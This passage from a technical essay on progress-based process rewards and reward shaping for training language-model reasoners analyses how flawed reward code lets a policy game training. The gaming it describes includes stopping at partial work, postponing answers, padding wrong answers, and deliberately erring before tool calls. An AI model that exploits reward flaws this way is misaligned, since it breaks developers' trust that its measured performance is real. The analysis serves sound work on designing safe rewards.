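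There are other possible explanations. The provers may have been too strong, since a model that solves 65% of the graphs would solve about 98% with four independent attempts at each. Nonzero progress can also be noise. Prakash and Buvanesh used three rollouts per state for VinePPO, and if they used as few here, two estimates of the same 65% success rate would differ about two thirds of the time. They also had to implement progress rewards themselves because no official code was available. The experiment shows that success on the task isn't enough to make a model a good prover, but the experiment is weak evidence against well-chosen provers.

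Another option is to give a model part of the answer as a hint. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a group of answers includes both correct and incorrect ones. If a hint raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10%, that chance rises from 0.8% to 57% for a group of eight answers.

Several recent methods use hints in this way:

- *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes hints that summarize some of the reasoning in a reference solution without revealing the answer. The model gets them only during training.
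- *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reveals the first part of the reference solution after every attempt at a question has failed, and keeps guided attempts only if they improve the reward.
- *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) makes the hints more explicit until an attempt succeeds. At the last level, the model gets the full solution and only has to paraphrase it.

These methods use hints to produce successful solutions for training, not to score steps, so they are only indirect evidence for giving hints to a prover. But they show that a model can start solving a problem without any change to its parameters, which is what a prover needs.

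Using such a model as a prover would make it harder to reward steps that its hint already contains. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* includes the problem of finding the number bases $b$ above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The key step is to rewrite $9b+7$ as $9(b+7)-56$, which shows that $b+7$ must divide 56. If the prover's hint includes this step, the policy makes little progress by finding it, because the prover could have continued without it. Listing the divisors of 56 might still count as progress. If the hint were the full solution, a capable prover would succeed from almost any prefix, so progress would vanish again.

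The prover in the hidden-sequence experiment avoided this because it had the whole answer but was unreliable at writing it out, so every correct token the policy wrote made the prover more likely to succeed. By the same reasoning, a small model that has the reference solution but often fails to follow it might be a better prover than a large model with the same solution.

Developers can also do without a prover by adding easier problems. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the large graphs with an equal number that had five branches of five nodes, and the model learned to solve the large ones from outcome rewards alone. But the easier problems had to require the right skills. With only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, and with branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. Neither habit worked on the large graphs. The model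 also learned to solve the large graphs when it trained on all the sizes in equal proportions, so a developer may not need to know in advance which easier problems will help.

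## Adding progress to the outcome reward without changing the best policy

When a prover's progress scores are added to the outcome reward, the policy that earns the most total reward may no longer be the one that gives the most correct answers. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which added rewards can never cause this. Progress is one of them if training also credits each step with the progress of all later steps. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, so the 1999 result doesn't cover their method.

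### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell considered rewards built from a potential, which is any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the added reward is

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which the learner shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 1, a delay costs nothing.

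*Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem's two halves. If the added reward has this form, every policy that is best with it is also best without it. If it doesn't, there is some task in which no policy that is best with the added reward is best without it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes clear that the second half is a worst-case claim, which applies when nothing is known about the task. On a particular task, a reward of another form may leave the best policy unchanged. For example, the earlier scheme that gave 0.2 for a valid step and −0.5 for an invalid one wasn't potential-based, but finishing the problem was still the best policy under it.

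For step-by-step reasoning with γ = 1, the proof of the first half takes a few lines. A solution of $H$ steps passes through the states $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_{H+1}$, where $s_1$ is the question and $s_{H+1}$ the finished solution. The added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[\Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)\right] = \Phi(s_{H+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

because every state in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If all finished solutions have a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains, and that depends on nothing but the question. The total reward of every solution to that question shifts by the same amount, and so does the average reward of every policy.

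This proves slightly more than the theorem claims, since the whole ranking of policies stays the same. The best policy among those a neural network can represent therefore also stays best, which is useful for language models because a network can't represent every possible policy.

The proof also works for any Φ. Even if a verifier's predictions for unfinished solutions are very inaccurate, they can't change which policy is best, as long as they enter the reward only as differences and the sum includes all of those differences. A policy also can't gain reward by making a mistake and then correcting it, because the negative reward for the mistake cancels any positive reward for the correction.

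*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only that the added reward leaves the best policies unchanged, not that it helps training find them faster. A bad potential can slow learning without limit, for instance by steering exploration away from useful states.

### What progress adds up to

Progress scaled by α is the change in $\alpha V^\mu$, so the potential is α times the prover's chance of success. It departs from the textbook form in one respect. The value of a finished solution is the outcome reward $R$, because the prover has nothing left to do. The progress rewards for a solution to question $x$ therefore add up to $R - V^\mu(x)$, and with the outcome reward included, the total is

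$$R + \alpha\left[R - V^\mu(x)\right] = (1+\alpha)\,R - \alpha V^\mu(x)$$

In the earlier four-line solution, the prover's success rate was 0.2 at the start and 0.1 after the mistake. If the model adds a last line with the correct answer, that line gets a progress reward of +0.9, and the progress rewards sum to 0.8. If the answer is wrong, the line gets −0.1, and the sum is −0.2. With α = 1, adding the outcome reward gives a total of 1.8 for the correct answer and −0.2 for the wrong one. Every other correct solution to this question also gets 1.8, regardless of its length or how its progress is spread across the lines.

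The end value is nonzero here, but it is a multiple of the outcome reward the developer wants to maximize, so adding it only scales that reward. If one policy gets more answers right than another, its total reward is also higher, by $1+\alpha$ times the difference in outcome reward.

### Why values fail where advantages don't

Jia and colleagues prove a more general version. If $J(\pi)$ is the average outcome reward of π, and $J_{A^\mu}(\pi)$ is the average total that π earns when the only rewards are the prover's advantages, then

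$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

for any two policies. The equation follows from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. According to this lemma, the gap between two policies is the sum of the amounts by which π's steps improve on μ's average step, measured in the states that π itself reaches. Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on π, a policy that maximizes one side maximizes the other. The result concerns averages rather than single solutions, so it also covers steps with unpredictable results, such as a call to a search engine.

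The same isn't true of values. Jia and colleagues construct a task with two successive choices. The first leads to state b or state c and earns nothing. The second earns 1 or 0 in b, and 2/3 or 1/2 in c. Their prover goes to b and always makes the worse second choice. The table shows the prover's scores for each route when the policy makes the better second choice.

| Route | True reward | Values of the two steps | Sum of values | Advantages of the two steps | Sum of advantages |
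|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0, then 1 | 1 | 0, then 1 | 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2, then 2/3 | 7/6 | 1/2, then 1/6 | 2/3 |

A policy that maximizes the sum of values goes through c and loses a third of the achievable reward. The sum includes the prover's expected reward of 1/2 from c at the first step, then includes it again at the second step as part of the 2/3. The advantage at the second step is only 1/6 because it subtracts the 1/2 already reached after the first step.

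Jia and colleagues use values as the only reward. If the developer adds them to the outcome reward with weight α, the route through b totals $1+\alpha$ and the route through c totals $2/3 + 7\alpha/6$, so the wrong route has the higher total only when α is above 2. A modest weight would not have changed the best route in this task, though the values can count the same success more times in a longer solution.

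They also bound the damage from an imperfect reward model. Suppose the reward model's mean squared error is ε, and training finds a policy within δ of the best for that model. The policy then falls short of the true best by at most $2H\sqrt{C\varepsilon} + \delta$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ is at least 1 and grows if policies can reach states that are rare in the data. The bound is weak for long solutions. With 20 steps, a typical error of 0.05 per step and the ideal $C = 1$, the first term is 2, but no policy can fall short by more than 1.

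A PAV can do much better than this bound because its errors in the middle of a solution cancel when the step rewards are added up, leaving only the errors in its first and last predictions. The first prediction is based on the question alone, so its error is the same for every solution and doesn't change which policy is best. A developer can remove the other error by using the checked answer in place of the last prediction.

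### The objective that PAV training uses

All of this depends on adding up progress over the states that the policy itself reaches. Setlur and colleagues refer to potential functions when they introduce progress, but their training objective is

$$J(\pi) + \alpha \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim \pi'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a_h \sim \pi}\left[A^\mu(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

where π′ is the policy as it was before the update. The progress term keeps the old policy's states and changes only the steps taken in them. A step therefore gets no credit for leading to a state where more progress is possible, and its weight in the update is $Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$. This is own-step credit for the process reward, and the cancelling sum doesn't apply to it.

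Jia and colleagues present their theorem as a guarantee for the approach of Setlur and colleagues, which they describe as running a policy gradient algorithm on a reward model fitted to $A^\mu$. An ordinary policy gradient on that reward would use return-to-go credit and have the guarantee, but the update rule Setlur and colleagues published is different.

For example, suppose a model can open a solution with step a or step b. After step a, the best possible continuation always succeeds, but the prover succeeds only 20% of the time. After step b, the best continuation succeeds 90% of the time and the prover 60%. The policy has already learned the best continuation of both. The table gives the credit for each step, omitting the prover's value before the step because it is the same for both.

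| α | Own-step credit for a | Own-step credit for b | Return-to-go credit for a | Return-to-go credit for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 2.70 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 3.90 | 6.00 | 5.40 |

Under own-step credit, b scores higher than a once α exceeds 0.25, and training then moves the policy towards b, which fails one time in ten. Under return-to-go credit, a scores higher at every α. In the task that Jia and colleagues used to defend advantages, own-step credit also gives the wrong first step the higher score once α exceeds 2/3.

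Setlur and colleagues chose α on a validation set, using 5.0 for the 2B policy and 3.0 for the 9B policy. Most values between 0.5 and 6.0 improved on outcome rewards alone. At α = 5, a prover preference of 0.05 outweighs a difference of up to 0.25 in the policy's own success rate. Because these weights helped, the prover and the policy probably seldom disagreed that much in these runs, or the policies were still too far from their best for it to matter. The improvement doesn't show that the policies were moving toward the best policy.

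### Why not simply use the safe version?

Return-to-go credit keeps the best policy, but at a price. The later progress rewards cancel just as they do over the whole solution, so the credit for a step in state $s_h$ is

$$R + \alpha\left[R - V^\mu(s_h)\right] = (1+\alpha)\,R - \alpha V^\mu(s_h)$$

The last term depends only on the state, so it is a baseline and drops out of the average update. This leaves the update from outcome rewards, multiplied by $1+\alpha$. In the previous section, this result held for a policy that acts as its own prover. With return-to-go credit, it holds for every prover, including one that already has the answer.

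The consequences are worst for questions that the policy always gets wrong. In the earlier example, a substitution raised the value from 0.4 to 0.8 before two mistakes ruined the solution. Its return-to-go credit was −0.4, while own-step credit gives it +0.4. Any other step from that state would also have received a return-to-go credit of −0.4 if the solution failed, because the formula reduces to $-\alpha V^\mu(s_h)$ when $R = 0$. So if every answer is wrong, good and bad steps from the same state receive the same return-to-go credit.

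The fast learning in the hidden-sequence experiment therefore depended on the part of the method that the theorem doesn't cover. With a plain policy gradient and exact values, a developer has to choose between a process reward that can't change the best policy and one that can provide a training signal the outcome reward doesn't.

The choice is less stark for algorithms that learn their own value function and use it to judge steps. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, shaping lowers the best achievable value of each state and step by exactly Φ(s). If Φ already estimates success well, the learner has only a small remainder to learn, which it can do faster without changing the best policy. The learned values must then come from the shaped reward throughout, as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* notes.

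Another option is to lower α towards zero late in training, so that the last updates follow the outcome reward alone, which favors step a. This works only if the policy still writes a often enough for those updates to reinforce it. A large α earlier in training may have made a so rare that training on the outcome reward would take very long to make it common again.

### Provers that agree with the policy

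Own-step credit doesn't change the best policy when the prover ranks steps in the same order as the policy. A Best-of-K prover built from the current policy always ranks them this way, as the previous section showed. When the rankings match, the step with the highest $Q^\pi$ also has the highest $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\mu$, whatever α is. A policy that always takes the step with the highest value under its own continuation is already the best policy, because no change to its steps can improve it.

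But the prover has to be updated as the policy improves. Suppose the policy at the start of training succeeds 5% of the time after step a and 20% after step b. A Best-of-4 prover turns these rates into about 0.2 and 0.6, the prover values in the example above. At this point, b is the better step for both the policy and the prover. Training then raises the policy's success rates to 100% after a and 90% after b, but a frozen prover, like those of Setlur and colleagues, still has values of 0.2 and 0.6. The prover was safe because it ranked the steps in the same order as the policy, but now it holds the policy back by favoring b, the worse step.

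A perfect prover would also leave the best policy unchanged, because it ranks steps by the best achievable success after each one, as the policy should end up doing. But like any very strong prover, it would give nearly every step a progress of zero.

If α is very large, the outcome reward becomes negligible and the policy takes whichever step the prover rates highest. This policy is at least as good as the prover, by a standard result in reinforcement learning, but it can still be much worse than the best policy. Setlur and colleagues note that their progress term resembles earlier methods for imitating an expert, and they rely on the outcome term to improve the policy beyond the prover. At α = 5, the outcome term has a sixth of the total weight.

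In 2018, Wen Sun, Drew Bagnell and Byron Boots proposed a compromise in which the learner looks ahead a limited number of steps, using a reward shaped with an expert's value function. Applied to progress rewards, a window of $k$ steps would give step $h$ the credit $V^\mu(s_{h+k}) - V^\mu(s_h)$. This is own-step credit when $k = 1$ and return-to-go credit when the window reaches the end. One step is enough if the expert is perfect, but the learner has to look further ahead as the expert gets worse.

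In the example, a window of two might be enough. Suppose the policy follows step a with a line from which the prover succeeds 95% of the time, and follows b with one from which it succeeds 75% of the time. The two-step credit is then higher for a, because the prover can use a once the policy has written the hard part. A failed solution would still earn credit for progress made within the window. The disadvantage is that filler placed before a useful line also gets credit for that line, which doesn't happen with own-step credit.

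### The value of a finished solution

Even with return-to-go credit, several common choices can interfere with the cancellation, most importantly the value assigned to a finished solution. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that shaping can change the best policy in tasks that end, unless every end state has a potential of zero. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the theory to potentials that depend on more than the current state, and gives a condition under which the best policies in such tasks don't change. In each case, whether the best policy changes depends on whether the policy's choices can affect the amount left over after the cancellation.

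Progress passes this test when the last value is the true outcome. It can fail if the last value is a verifier's prediction. Suppose α is 5, and a verifier gives 0.95 to a wrong but well-presented solution and 0.70 to a correct but unusual one. The wrong solution totals 0 + 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 and the correct one 1 + 5 × 0.70 = 4.50, before subtracting the same amount from both. With the checked outcome as the last value, the totals are 0 and 6. In general, a wrong solution beats a correct one if the verifier prefers it by more than 1/α. (An end value that is too high for unfinished work can also make it pay to stop early.)

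Rewards based on log probabilities, such as the one Yoon and colleagues use, have a related problem. Before any rescaling, their gains add up to the log probability of the reference answer at the end minus its log probability at the start. A wrong solution that leaves the right answer with a probability of 0.1 ends with a log probability of −2.3, while one that leaves it at 0.001 ends with −6.9, a gap several times the reward for a correct answer.

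For example, policy A might be right 70% of the time and policy B 50%. When wrong, A is more confident, leaving the correct answer a probability of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for B. If correct solutions end at a probability of 0.98 and the log gains have a weight of 1, A averages −1.39 and B −0.66, so B gets the higher reward with fewer correct answers. Setting the end potential to zero for every finished solution would correct this ranking.

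### Discounting, updates and normalization

The discount factor in the shaping reward has to match the learner's. Plain progress has no discount, so its rewards don't cancel if the learner discounts later rewards. Suppose the learner uses γ = 0.99, and a model raises the prover's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8 in one line and then gives a wrong answer. The gain is 0.6, the discounted loss is 0.79, and the total is −0.19. If the model writes 100 lines of filler before the wrong answer, the filler gets no reward, but it delays the loss, which shrinks to 0.29 after discounting. The total becomes +0.31. With the matching reward $0.99\,V^\mu(s') - V^\mu(s)$, each line of filler gets a reward of −0.008 before discounting, and the total is −0.20 in both cases.

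The verifier can change during training without affecting which policy is best. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds for a changing potential if each state keeps the potential it had when the learner reached it. In language-model training, this means one version of the verifier should score a whole solution. The next batch can use a new version, because that changes only the constant for each question.

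The sum is wrong if the version changes halfway through a solution, which could happen in a long task that runs while training continues. If the old version gives the state at the changeover 0.5 and the new version gives it 0.7, the step before it is scored up to 0.5 and the step after it from 0.7, which makes the solution's total 0.2 too low. Using the first prediction for that state in both differences prevents this.

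Normalization in GRPO causes problems more often. The process-reward version in *DeepSeekMath* pools the step rewards of all answers in a group, subtracts the mean from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. It then sums the normalized rewards from each step to the end of the answer. Because the mean is subtracted once per step, the number of steps in a solution affects its total.

Suppose the prover solves a question 40% of the time, and the policy writes four wrong answers, three with ten steps and one with 30. The progress rewards for each answer add up to −0.4. The average over all 60 steps is −1.6/60, or about −0.027, so subtracting it adds about 0.027 to each step's reward. The short answers now total −0.13 each and the long one +0.40, so the policy learns to write longer wrong answers. If all four answers were right, the totals would be +0.20 for each short answer and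 −0.60 for the long one, and the policy would learn to write shorter ones. This mechanism led one of the models in *ScalePRM* to put its whole solution into a single step.

A developer can avoid this by summing each solution's rewards before subtracting the group's average total. But if GRPO then gives every step of a solution that one normalized total, progress has no effect. The total is $(1+\alpha)R$ minus a constant. Subtracting the average removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $1+\alpha$, which leaves the same value GRPO would have computed from the outcomes alone.

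Under own-step credit, subtracting a pooled average is mostly harmless because it acts as a baseline for each step and doesn't accumulate over the solution.

### The KL penalty

If training also penalizes moving away from a reference model, with weight β, the best policy multiplies that model's probability for each solution by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. Replacing $R$ with $(1+\alpha)R - \alpha V^\mu(x)$ changes this policy. The term $\alpha V^\mu(x)$ is the same for every solution to a given problem, so it cancels in the rescaling, but the factor $1+\alpha$ remains and has the same effect as dividing β by $1+\alpha$.

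With β = 0.5 and a reference model that solves a question 10% of the time, the best policy under the outcome reward solves it 45% of the time. Adding progress with α = 1 raises this to 86%, but it also moves the policy further from the reference model than the developer intended, and the comparison with outcome rewards is no longer fair. Multiplying β by $1+\alpha$ restores the original balance. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every solution also restores it, because the progress rewards then sum to a constant.

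Setlur and colleagues used a β of 0.001, so small that the penalty hardly affects the theoretical optimum in either case. Their own-step credit has no equivalent formula because its process rewards don't reduce to a multiple of the outcome reward.

### Recent claims of invariance

Several papers from 2026 appeal to the shaping theorem, some more carefully than others. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which trains models to write proofs that a program can check, defines an ideal potential that rises with the true chance of success. Because that chance is unknown, the paper treats the potential as a guide to what a good step reward should look like and claims no formal guarantee. That caution is sensible, although the theorem's guarantee would still hold if the potential were merely inaccurate. It would not cover training on a signal that only resembles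 the difference in potential.

A stronger claim comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. They train a reward model to judge how well organized and economical a solution's reasoning is, and use it to adjust the outcome reward:

$$r = r_v\left(1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\sigma(r_t)\right)$$

Here $r_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma(r_t)$ is the reasoning score mapped to a value between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.2, so a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1. They state a theorem that this reward has the same set of best policies as $r_v$ alone.

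The new reward can change which policies are best. Two policies that always answer correctly are equally good under $r_v$, but if one scores 0.9 for its reasoning and the other 0.5, they earn 0.98 and 0.90 under the new reward, so only the first can be among the best.

The proof defines a potential for each state and takes differences, as the shaping theorem requires. But when Zhang and colleagues add up the differences, the potential of the finished response remains, and they keep it as the bonus. The standard argument works only if that term is zero or the same for every response. Their potential also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which the text so far doesn't determine. The second half of the proof drops this dependence and proves the ordinary theorem for a different reward.

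Part of the claim still holds. If some policy answers every question correctly, a policy that is best under the new reward must do so as well, because it would choose the best-reasoned correct solution each time. A real model can't always do that, so the new reward can rank a less accurate model higher. A model that is right 90% of the time with a reasoning score of 0.2 earns 0.756, while one that is right 85% of the time with a score of 0.9 earns 0.833. However, the bonus can never make up for losing more than a fifth of the correct answers.

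Setting the final potential to zero would repair the proof, but it would also remove the whole bonus, which is the only reason to use the method. Preferring well-organized solutions is reasonable, but it is a second goal that sacrifices some correct answers, however few. The gains of roughly two to four points that Zhang and colleagues report over the plain outcome reward don't depend on the theorem. Zhang and colleagues' other theorem, on the speed of improvement, has the same separate variance term as the theorem for provers in Setlur and colleagues, and the direct calculation in the previous section gives no such term here either.

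*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards tool calls by models that answer questions about images. Such a model reasons, runs code that might crop or enlarge the image, and then reasons about the result. The model must give a short answer just before the tool call and another after it has reasoned about the result. Each answer scores +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and the tool call earns the second score minus the first. A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns +2, and a call that leaves a right answer right or a wrong answer wrong earns 0.

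This is a difference in potential over part of a solution. The sum reduces to the score after the call minus the score before it, and the policy controls both, because it wrote the reasoning that led to the first answer. Feng and colleagues point out that a model can't exploit this difference by writing down its conclusion early, since that raises both scores. But a model can still exploit it by being wrong before the call, which lowers the first score.

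The update can even encourage this. Suppose all four answers in a group end up correct, but two were wrong before the tool call and two were already right. The outcome reward is the same for all four. The tool rewards are 2, 2, 0 and 0, which become +1, +1, −1 and −1 after normalization. Feng and colleagues apply this score to the whole text whenever the difference isn't negative, so the reasoning that led to a wrong first answer becomes more likely and the reasoning that led to a right one becomes less likely. They don't apply the score when a call does harm, so losses no longer offset gains in the sum. They also normalize it separately from the outcome.

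Either of two changes would remove this incentive. The first is to also reward the reasoning before the call for its own change in score, measured from an answer given to the question alone. The rewards would then add up to the final score minus a constant. The second is to apply the tool reward only to the code and the reasoning after it, so that only the outcome reward would apply to the first answer.

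## Checking that stopping at partial work does not pay

A model that can reliably do only the first half of a problem can stop there. Whether stopping increases its reward depends mostly on how the reward code scores a solution without an answer. The shaping theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same only if the last value in the sum is zero, or the true outcome, for every solution that ends. Abandoned solutions can easily violate this condition.

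### A safe halfway point

Suppose the prover solves a question 20% of the time when it starts from scratch. The policy writes a few safe lines that raise the prover's success rate to 70%, but gets the remaining work right only 30% of the time.

If the policy tries and succeeds, it earns an outcome reward of 1, and its progress rewards add up to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it fails, it earns no outcome reward, and its progress rewards add up to −0.2. With a weight of α on progress, trying earns on average

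$$0.3 + \alpha\,(0.3 \times 0.8 - 0.7 \times 0.2) = 0.3 + 0.1\alpha$$

If the code adds nothing after the last safe line, a policy that stops there keeps a progress reward of (0.7 − 0.2)α = 0.5α, and stopping beats trying once α exceeds 0.75. If the code instead scores the unfinished solution as a failure, the last value is 0 and stopping yields −0.2α. Trying is then better by 0.3(1 + α) for any weight α.

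| α | Trying | Stopping, if it keeps the last value | Stopping, if it counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.50 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.50 | −1.00 |

Setlur and colleagues chose the last two weights for training. Their method uses own-step credit, so these totals don't describe their runs. But a developer who copied the weight of 5, summed the rewards and forgot to account for unfinished solutions would reward stopping three times as much as trying.

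More generally, if the prover succeeds with probability $v$ at the stopping point and the policy with probability $p$, the policy gains by stopping under the faulty scoring whenever $p < \alpha v/(1+\alpha)$. At α = 5, the policy in the example would have to succeed more than 58% of the time to gain by continuing. A policy at least as good as its prover never gains by stopping, even with the faulty scoring.

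The leftover potential can change the best policy because the learner chooses where to stop. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the exit with no reward scores higher for any discount factor above about 0.1.

Grześ found that leaving out the shaping reward for the final step, as he had earlier suggested, doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the two exits can differ in potential in the same way. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state a run stops does solve it, as long as this includes runs that stop at a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue. For example, a language model's half-written solution can have a potential of 0.7 while the model is still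 writing, and 0 if the model stops there.

### How the mistake gets into real systems

Code that scores a solution at every line break may miss the last line, which has no break after it. Leaving that line unscored repeats the remedy that Grześ rejected. Suppose the hard part takes two lines, a calculation and then the answer. The prover's success rate is 1 after a correct calculation and 0.1 after a wrong one. If the answer line gets no process reward, a failed attempt loses only 0.1 in progress instead of 0.2, and trying earns 0.3 + 0.17α. A policy that ends with an unscored "I'll stop here" still earns 0.5α, so stopping earns more than trying once α exceeds about 0.91.

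Length limits can also cause this mistake. Setlur and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens, and every training run needs some cap. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, note that a finite horizon biases potential-based shaping. When the cap cuts off a solution at the halfway point, the solution still receives 0.5α if the code sets its outcome reward to 0 but leaves the verifier's last prediction in the sum. The policy can then get this reward by writing until it reaches the cap, without deciding to stop. Grześ's rule removes the bias at any length.

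The prover needs the same token limit as the policy. If the policy has used 500 of its 512 tokens, its true chance of finishing may be close to zero, but a prover that gets a fresh 512 tokens for each rollout might still succeed 70% of the time. The measured value then stays at 0.7 until the cutoff, where it drops to 0. The total is still right if the code includes this drop, but own-step credit assigns the process loss only to the last step, not to the filler that used up the tokens. If the prover has only the remaining tokens, the value falls as the filler accumulates.

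Some developers might prefer to leave truncated solutions out of the update, since a cutoff is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning. Excluding them creates a smaller version of the same incentive. If 30% of a group's answers are correct, a wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.3 under GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, while an excluded solution gets no update. Training makes wrong answers less likely, and some of the probability they lose can go to solutions that run past the limit.

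The hardest endings to score are explicit admissions such as "I could not finish this problem." A prover that continues from this line can ignore it and solve the problem as often as before, so rollouts give the line a value of about 0.7, and a verifier trained on them will learn to predict that value. The prediction accurately estimates how often the prover would succeed if it continued, but the solution has already ended. The code therefore has to use the answer check for every solution that has ended, and the check has to return 0 when it finds no answer. If the check returns an error instead and the code falls back on the verifier, the model will again be rewarded for stopping at partial work.

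### Putting off the attempt

Correct scoring of the ending doesn't remove the problem under own-step credit. Suppose the policy at the halfway point can attempt the answer in one line or restate the question, a null step with a progress of 0. The attempt makes a progress of +0.3 if it succeeds and −0.7 if it fails, for an average of

$$0.3 \times 0.3 - 0.7 \times 0.7 = -0.40$$

The average process reward for attempting the answer is the policy's success rate minus the prover's. A policy that is weaker than its prover therefore loses process reward, on average, when it attempts the answer, and it can avoid the loss by writing something else.

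The outcome term discourages this, because the policy can't get a correct answer without an attempt. The table gives the full own-step credit, $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\mu$, for each choice.

| Next line | Credit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt the answer | 0.3 − 0.4α | 0.10 | −0.10 | −1.70 |
| Restate, then attempt | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Restate, and never attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
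| Stop, counted as failure | −0.7α | −0.35 | −0.70 | −3.50 |

(The middle rows give the credit for the restatement alone, when there is still room for more lines.)

Restating first has a higher credit than attempting immediately for every positive α, and the same is true on the next line. A policy that could count its remaining tokens exactly would postpone the attempt until the last possible line and lose only time. A language model is unlikely to count this precisely, so it will sometimes run out of tokens before making an attempt. As this becomes more common, the credit for restating falls from 0.3 towards 0. If α is below 0.75, attempting eventually becomes the better choice, which limits the stalling. If α is higher, a restatement that never leads to an attempt still gets more credit than an attempt.

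This is derived from Setlur and colleagues' update rule, not from an experiment. The nearest published case is their model that only rephrased the question, but they had rewarded it for a strong prover's value instead of progress. Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiment may be another case, since the provers were much stronger than the policy and the policy often ended up repeating itself. Noisy progress estimates or provers that disagreed with the policy would also explain the repetition.

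Setlur and colleagues' successful runs had some protection because their policies overtook the provers within a few updates, after which the average attempt gained process reward instead of losing it. A developer who keeps rebuilding a Best-of-K prover from the current policy gives up this protection. At a policy success rate of 30%, a Best-of-4 prover succeeds 76% of the time, so the average attempt loses 0.46, however much the policy has improved on its earlier versions. The prover still ranks individual lines correctly, but this helps only if the policy can learn which lines are good.

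### Learning which attempts are good

The average of −0.40 combines correct and wrong attempts. A correct line gets a credit of 1 + 0.3α, a wrong one gets −0.7α, and a restatement gets at most 1. The correct line therefore always has the highest credit, and a policy that can tell it apart from the wrong ones learns to write it.

Suppose one question comes up repeatedly, α is 1, and a restatement leads to an attempt on the next line. The policy initially attempts the answer half the time, and 30% of its attempts are correct. After one exponential update with a learning rate of 0.5, it attempts the answer 48% of the time, but 54% of its attempts are correct. After three updates, it attempts the answer 51% of the time, and about 90% of its attempts are correct.

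On new questions, the policy has to identify promising attempts using features it learned from other questions. If it can't distinguish correct attempts from wrong ones, training can change only how often it makes an attempt, and the direction of that change depends on the average credit attempts receive. Attempting becomes better than postponing once attempts succeed more often than the prover's 70%. That rate is difficult to reach on a hard question, and a policy that has mostly stopped making attempts produces few examples to learn from.

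Return-to-go credit removes the gain from postponing because it also counts the attempt that follows against the restatement. Attempting now and restating first both get 0.3 − 0.4α, while never attempting gets −0.7α. However, return-to-go credit also removes the extra training signal that progress was supposed to provide.

Setting the potential of every finished solution to zero is safe when the code adds up all the rewards, but it makes stalling worse under own-step credit. A policy that is certain of the answer at the halfway point would get 1 − 0.7α for writing it immediately and 1 for restating the question first. If the potential of a finished solution is its true outcome instead, writing the answer gets 1 + 0.3α, so the policy no longer gains by delaying.

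Methods that set the potential to zero at the end can at least limit how large it gets before then. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) trains simulated robots with a potential learned from a vision language model's comparisons of pairs of images. It keeps the potential below 0.9, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so the final step earns at least 0.1. Progress rewards with α = 5 far exceed this limit. The potential at the halfway point would be 3.5, so even a correct final answer would earn 1 − 3.5 = −2.5.

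### Rewards for approaching the goal

In the oldest well-known case of rewarding partial progress, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*) trained a learner to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. With a shaping reward that seemed reasonable, the learner rode in circles and collected the reward again on every lap.

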